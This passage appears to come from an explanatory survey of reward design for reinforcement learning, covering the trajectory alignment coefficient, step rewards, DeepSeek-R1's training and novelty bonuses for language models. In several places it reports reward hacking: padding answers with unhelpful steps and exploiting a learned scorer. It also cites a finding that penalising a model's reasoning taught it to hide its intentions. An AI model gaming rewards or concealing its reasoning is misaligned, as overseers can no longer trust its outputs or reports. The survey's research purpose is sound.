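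The automatic checks can also do harm. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns frequent rewards for moving forward, but the task has no moment of success to record. Because the reward was high and no successes were recorded, the check reported reward hacking after every test run, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. The resulting agents had an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the environment's ordinary reward for the same total number of episodes.

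### Checking a reward before training

Each round of these searches trains new agents, which is slow. A designer can instead compare a reward's ranking of some recorded behaviour with a person's ranking. CARD makes a simple comparison of this kind between successes and failures. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the idea into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. It applies Kendall's tau to pairs of behaviours that a person has compared. If there are no ties,

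coefficient = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / (all pairs).

In the driving example, the reward is 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who completes 90 percent of trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. Someone who considers that much risk unacceptable would rank the parked car higher. If their ranking matches the reward's on the other five pairs, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Raising the crash penalty above 90 would bring the coefficient to 1.

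When all the behaviours start from the same states and episodes don't end, potential-based shaping leaves their ranking unchanged, so it doesn't affect the coefficient.

In the first test, 11 practitioners chose between finished rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Seeing the coefficient made them 41 percent more successful at picking rewards that produced good agents. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then asked another 11 practitioners to do something harder, which was to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The practitioners watched 15 pairs of video clips and saw which landing in each pair an expert preferred. They could all see the return that their current weights gave to every clip, but only one of the two groups also saw the coefficient.

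That group reported a 30 percent lower workload, and agents trained on its rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the other group. The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups had only six and five people, so its true size is very uncertain. Agents trained on the environment's own hand-written reward landed successfully every time, so even with the coefficient, the practitioners' weights were still far from the best known ones.

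Participants who saw the coefficient changed the weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also automated the adjustment. They replaced the count of matching pairs with a smooth approximation, which lets a program improve the weights gradually. The learned weights led to landings in 70 percent of attempts, about the same as the weights chosen by people who saw the coefficient and significantly more than those chosen by people who didn't. However, the program learned from all 148 of the expert's comparisons, while the participants saw only 15.

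In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the same method used 1,429 comparisons of lap times to learn how much to reward progress along the track. The learned weight was 7, compared with 1 in the default reward, and it cut the average lap from 276 to 271 seconds. Since the method learned only this one weight, trying several values might have worked as well.

The coefficient depends on which behaviours people compare. If none of the clips shows a robot hopping backwards, a reward can score a perfect 1 and still favour hopping. But a designer can recognise a good method in a recording without having invented it. In the maze with the markers, the training reward gave the known corridor a return of 10 and the shortcut 7. A designer who saw both routes would prefer the shortcut, and the mismatch would reveal the faulty reward before any agent trained on it.

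## Do auxiliary rewards help language models learn to reason?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that, in reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The episode ends when the model finishes its answer or reaches a length limit. Nearly all training programs use γ = 1, so a correct answer is worth the same after 100 tokens as after 10,000.

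In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the code on test cases. This makes the task reward fairly reliable but sparse. The model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single number, which doesn't show where a failed solution went wrong. If each step has a 90 percent chance of being right and one mistake spoils the answer, about 12 percent of 20-step solutions succeed, and about 1.5 percent of 40-step solutions.

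A common training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. It then gives every token of an answer the same score, called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of 16 answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 3.9, and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. With a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, all 16 will be wrong 85 percent of the time.

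### Rewards for intermediate steps

A process reward model is a second network that scores each step of a solution. Some researchers train it on people's judgements of individual steps. Others let the language model finish the solution many times from the same point and use the share of correct answers as the label. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these automatic labels are often worse than human ones.

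If the score estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer, rewarding the model for the change in score at each step is potential-based shaping, provided that a finished solution has a potential of zero. If the question starts at 0.2 and three steps bring the score to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model receives 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, then −0.9 on finishing. The total is −0.2, as it would be for any other solution to the same question, so the best policy stays the same.

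In GRPO, however, this safe form has no effect if the program simply adds up the rewards for each answer. Every answer in the group gets the same extra −0.2, which disappears when the program subtracts the group's average.

The learner benefits only if it credits steps separately. If it credits each step with all later rewards, a correct answer counts for 0.6 at a point where the score was 0.4, and for 0.1 where it was 0.9. PPO's value function already makes this kind of correction. If the learner counts only the next reward, it gets direct feedback on each step but relies on the scorer's estimates, as the short-sighted agent relied on the designer's checkpoints.

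Many step rewards don't have the potential-based form. If the model earns the sum of its step scores, ten steps rated 0.8 earn 8, while a correct answer earns 1. The model can therefore gain by adding plausible steps that don't help solve the problem. Yang and colleagues describe work by Cheng and others (not the group behind HuRL), who found that adding up step rewards was a main cause of reward hacking. Cheng's group instead valued a solution by its lowest future step reward. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 then give a value of 0.2, which extra steps cannot raise.

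### What DeepSeek rewarded

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without rewarding individual reasoning steps. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between prescribed markers. The second reward is auxiliary, but it doesn't depend on how the model reasons.

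The researchers also skipped the usual first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit exploration. On AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model began to write longer answers, check its work and try alternative approaches, although the researchers did not directly reward these behaviors.

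Such a sparse reward was enough partly because the model, unlike an untrained agent in Montezuma's Revenge, already succeeded fairly often by chance at the start. According to the longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same approach failed in early tests with two smaller models, whose answers became longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. It did work on a small model specialised in mathematics, so size was probably not the only factor.

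The longer version also gives three reasons for avoiding process reward models:

- it is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning;
- it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale;
- the model learns to exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computing power.

DeepSeek did observe the third problem, but with a learned reward for helpful answers rather than for reasoning steps. That reward kept rising while the model's programming performance fell. DeepSeek therefore used learned rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's last stage. It presents its trouble with rewards for reasoning steps as practical experience and doesn't conclude that the approach can't work.

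The evidence is mixed on whether human reasoning patterns limit a model. Unlike R1-Zero, the final R1 model first learned from thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style. The table compares R1-Zero with R1 after its first stage of reinforcement learning and at the end of training. The first four rows show percentages of correct answers.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1, after first stage | R1, final |
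|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad | 88.1 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1,444 | 1,687 | 2,029 |

R1-Zero did better on the Chinese olympiad and in science, as the hypothesis predicts, but much worse at programming. The two models also differed in their rewards and in the rest of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the human-like examples. R1-Zero had also learned to write from human text, so it wasn't free of human methods.

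R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. To prevent this, DeepSeek gave R1 an extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This reward isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. If the model switches language for 10 percent of its words, it loses 0.1 of reward, so switching is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

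DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, language mixing got steadily worse. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics performance was about the same, and programming performance fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read, so in this case the auxiliary reward partly defined what the designers wanted.

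### Where step rewards have helped

Step rewards can be computed from checked answers, without a separate scorer. TreeRL, which Yang and colleagues describe, starts several continuations at points where the model is uncertain and uses their results to credit the steps. For example, if six of eight continuations from one step reach the right answer, and only two of eight from an alternative do, the first step was probably better. TreePO uses a similar tree to credit whole segments of a solution, which improves on GRPO's single score per answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that branching at uncertain points is more efficient and informative than sampling complete answers independently.

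Other methods use frequent rewards only at the start. DELTA-Code first rewards the model for the share of tests its program passes, and later only for passing all of them. SRL first rewards steps that resemble an expert's, which deliberately encourages imitation. It then rewards only correct answers, which allows the model to find something better than the expert's steps, provided that it still explores.

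Step rewards can also make reasoning less trustworthy. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others in which light pressure on a model's written reasoning could improve performance, but heavy penalties for undesirable reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions.

### Why counting breaks down for text

A novelty bonus could encourage a model to try other approaches without anyone having to judge its steps. But bonuses based on visit counts are of little use, because each state contains the whole text so far, and two answers share a state only while they are identical word for word. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token beginnings, so after a few sentences almost every state is new.

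Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to count similar answers together, since every answer is new if only exact matches are counted. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers, and used a hashing scheme to sort the embeddings into cells. But the embeddings hardly distinguished one way of reasoning from another, so most answers landed in the same few cells or neighbouring ones, and nearly every answer counted as familiar. Hashing images in MiniGrid had caused a similar problem.

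### A bonus for surprising answers

Dai and colleagues then based the bonus on the model's own probabilities. Their method, curiosity-driven exploration (CDE), has two versions. The version for GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, and a program checks it and assigns a reward r.
2. The program calculates the surprise B, which is the average of −log(probability) over the answer's tokens. It is high if the model considered its own words unlikely.
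3. It multiplies B by a constant α and caps the result at |r|/κ, where κ is another constant.
4. It multiplies this by a weight ω, which changes during training, and adds it to r.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, α and ω are 1, and κ is 4. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the surprise is 0.11. If it gives each token 0.5, the surprise is 0.69, which the cap reduces to 0.25. With the surprise added, a correct answer earns 1.11 in the first case and 1.25 in the second, while a wrong answer earns −0.89 and −0.75. The total is therefore highest for unexpected correct answers and lowest for confident mistakes.

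The second version is for PPO, which also learns a value function. Dai and colleagues gave the value network several outputs and trained each on a different random subset of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of these outputs, again capped. The outputs differ most on text unlike the training data, and the researchers proved that, in a simplified setting, their standard deviation approximates a count-based bonus.

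They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. The last column is the average single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC23 and MATH.

| Training | AIME 2024, one | AIME 2024, 16 | AIME 2025, one | AIME 2025, 16 | Average, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
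| GRPO | 20.8 | 41.9 | 21.0 | 39.2 | 48.2 |
| With surprise bonus | 23.3 | 48.5 | 23.5 | 42.5 | 50.6 |
| PPO | 17.8 | 36.0 | 17.5 | 33.7 | 46.5 |
| With 16 value heads | 20.5 | 41.9 | 20.0 | 38.8 | 48.6 |

The largest gain from the surprise bonus was 6.6 percentage points, or two questions on a 30-question AIME test. On MATH, where GRPO already reached 87.3 percent, the bonus added only 0.4 points.

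The gain also depended on removing the bonus. With a constant weight ω, the average was 48.2, the same as without a bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training, then dropped it abruptly. Dai and colleagues compared the schedules on the same benchmarks they used for the main result, which probably makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on new problems. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, agents did badly once the RND bonus faded. A language model may do better without the bonus because it can already reach the reward through ordinary sampling.

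The surprise bonus also helped keep the model's confidence informative. At first, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. This difference disappeared during training with GRPO alone but remained when the bonus was added.

### Estimating counts with coin flips

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates counts without sorting answers into cells. Its method, MERCI, uses a coin flipping network. Each time a state appears, the program draws random values of +1 or −1 and trains the network to predict them. Because the flips are random, the best prediction is their average so far. If a state has appeared four times with flips of +1, +1, −1 and +1, the average is 0.5 and its square is 1/4. The square varies by chance, but on average it is 1/n after n visits. MERCI flips 20 coins per visit to reduce the noise.

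The rest of the method works as follows:

1. A second copy of the language model reads each answer, and the coin flipping network estimates 1/n at every token.
2. The program keeps only the highest values that occur in runs of neighbouring tokens. It also removes irrelevant text, such as computer code in a mathematics answer.
3. It adds up the remaining values, divides by the length of the answer and takes the square root.
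4. It compares the results within each group of answers to the same question. Only answers with above-average novelty receive a bonus.
5. It adds the bonus to the answer's advantage, up to a fixed fraction of that advantage. If the fraction is 0.2, an advantage of 1 can rise to at most 1.2, and one of −1 to at most −0.8.

The third step adds the tokens' uncertainties before taking the square root. Reversing the order would make long answers look far more worth exploring than they are. If 100 tokens each have an uncertainty of 1, adding first gives 10, while taking the roots first gives 100.

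The cap in the last step is a fraction of the advantage, so it falls to zero when every answer in a group is wrong and all the advantages are zero. MERCI therefore gives no guidance on questions that the model never solves. CDE's surprise bonus can still distinguish between these answers if a wrong one earns −1, but GRPO then magnifies small differences in surprise, and the model may simply learn to make unusual mistakes.

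Zhang and colleagues tested MERCI with GRPO and with DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. For mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on six benchmarks, with 8 to 256 attempts per question. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Spider, a collection of databases it hadn't seen in training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, many | Spider, one attempt | Spider, 16 |
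|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 60.5 | 69.0 | 94.6 |
| GRPO | 40.5 | 65.2 | 74.7 | 82.9 |
| GRPO with MERCI | 42.2 | 67.4 | 78.0 | 85.6 |
| DAPO | 42.2 | 66.9 | 76.8 | 87.2 |
| DAPO with MERCI | 44.9 | 69.0 | 77.3 | 88.5 |

MERCI improved every average, by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Switching from GRPO to DAPO raised single-attempt accuracy in mathematics as much as adding MERCI to GRPO did. The choice of learner mattered about as much as the bonus, as it had in the Atari comparisons.

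On Spider, GRPO improved the model's first answers but lowered the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts, from 94.6 percent before training to 82.9 percent after. MERCI's bonus recovered less than a quarter of this loss.

### Entropy, confidence and other signals

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over several possible next tokens. Entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, but only 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99 percent. Researchers use the bonus because models often start giving nearly all the probability to a single token at every step early in training, and then stop finding new solutions. Unlike CDE's surprise bonus, it doesn't depend on which token the model picks, so it doesn't single out confident mistakes.

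Yang and colleagues report that models have reached strong results both with and without an entropy bonus. One reason for the mixed record may be that uncertainty is concentrated where the model decides what to try next. A uniform bonus also encourages randomness during calculations, where it is more likely to cause errors. Some newer methods therefore target only the most uncertain tokens.

Several other bonuses closely resemble those used in games. CD-RLHF uses the curiosity module's prediction error as a bonus on tokens that the model considered unlikely. i-MENTOR adapts RND to complete chains of reasoning and gives its bonus only for wrong solutions. Both still need a representation that separates new ideas from new wording. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can increase its bonus for unlikely tokens by writing incoherently, and that many solutions that look different may follow the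 same strategy.

A designer could instead count only final answers. If a model gives the answer 12 in nine attempts and 15 in one, a 1/√N bonus gives 0.33 for each 12 and 1 for the 15. This requires no embedding, but a wrong answer gets the same bonus as an equally rare correct one, and a new method earns nothing extra if it reaches the same answer as an old one.

Researchers disagree on whether to reward a model's uncertainty or its confidence. CDE rewards surprising answers, while INTUITOR uses the model's confidence as its only reward. DACE rewards confidence on easy problems and penalises it on hard ones.

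### One attempt or many?

A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50 percent, however many attempts it gets. A model with an even chance on every question also scores 50 percent on one attempt, but almost 100 percent if one correct answer in 16 attempts is enough. Exploration could therefore help by making a model more reliable or by widening the range of problems it can solve.

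CDE and MERCI brought small average gains of both kinds. But adding MERCI to GRPO raised accuracy over many attempts only on AIME and one other mathematics benchmark, and slightly lowered it on the remaining three. All the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, so the gains may not carry over to larger models.

It is also unclear which bonus works best. Yang and colleagues found in June 2026 that nobody had compared these novelty methods on a shared benchmark. A fair comparison would also have to give each method the same amount of computation. The surprise bonus adds almost none, because training already calculates the token probabilities, while MERCI has to run a second copy of the language model.

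Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, avoid the need for a bonus by training the model directly to succeed at least once in K attempts. Their method, MaxPO, credits each answer with

(average best reward in groups of K that include it) − (average best reward in groups of K that leave it out).

Suppose the model writes four answers and K is 2. If only one answer is correct, every pair that includes it succeeds and every pair without it fails, so its credit is 1. If two are correct, each gets 1/3, and if three are correct, each gets 0, because every pair then succeeds. Training therefore concentrates on questions the model seldom solves, without any measure of novelty.

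Takashiro and colleagues compared MaxPO with GRPO, an entropy bonus and PKPO, an earlier method that also optimises for several attempts. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO was competitive when the model had very few attempts, while MaxPO did best with a moderate or large number. With 256 attempts, MaxPO beat PKPO by 5.2 percent on the larger model and 2.4 percent on the smaller one. MaxPO is therefore most useful when a program can check many answers and pick out a correct one, and less useful when a user sees only the first answer.
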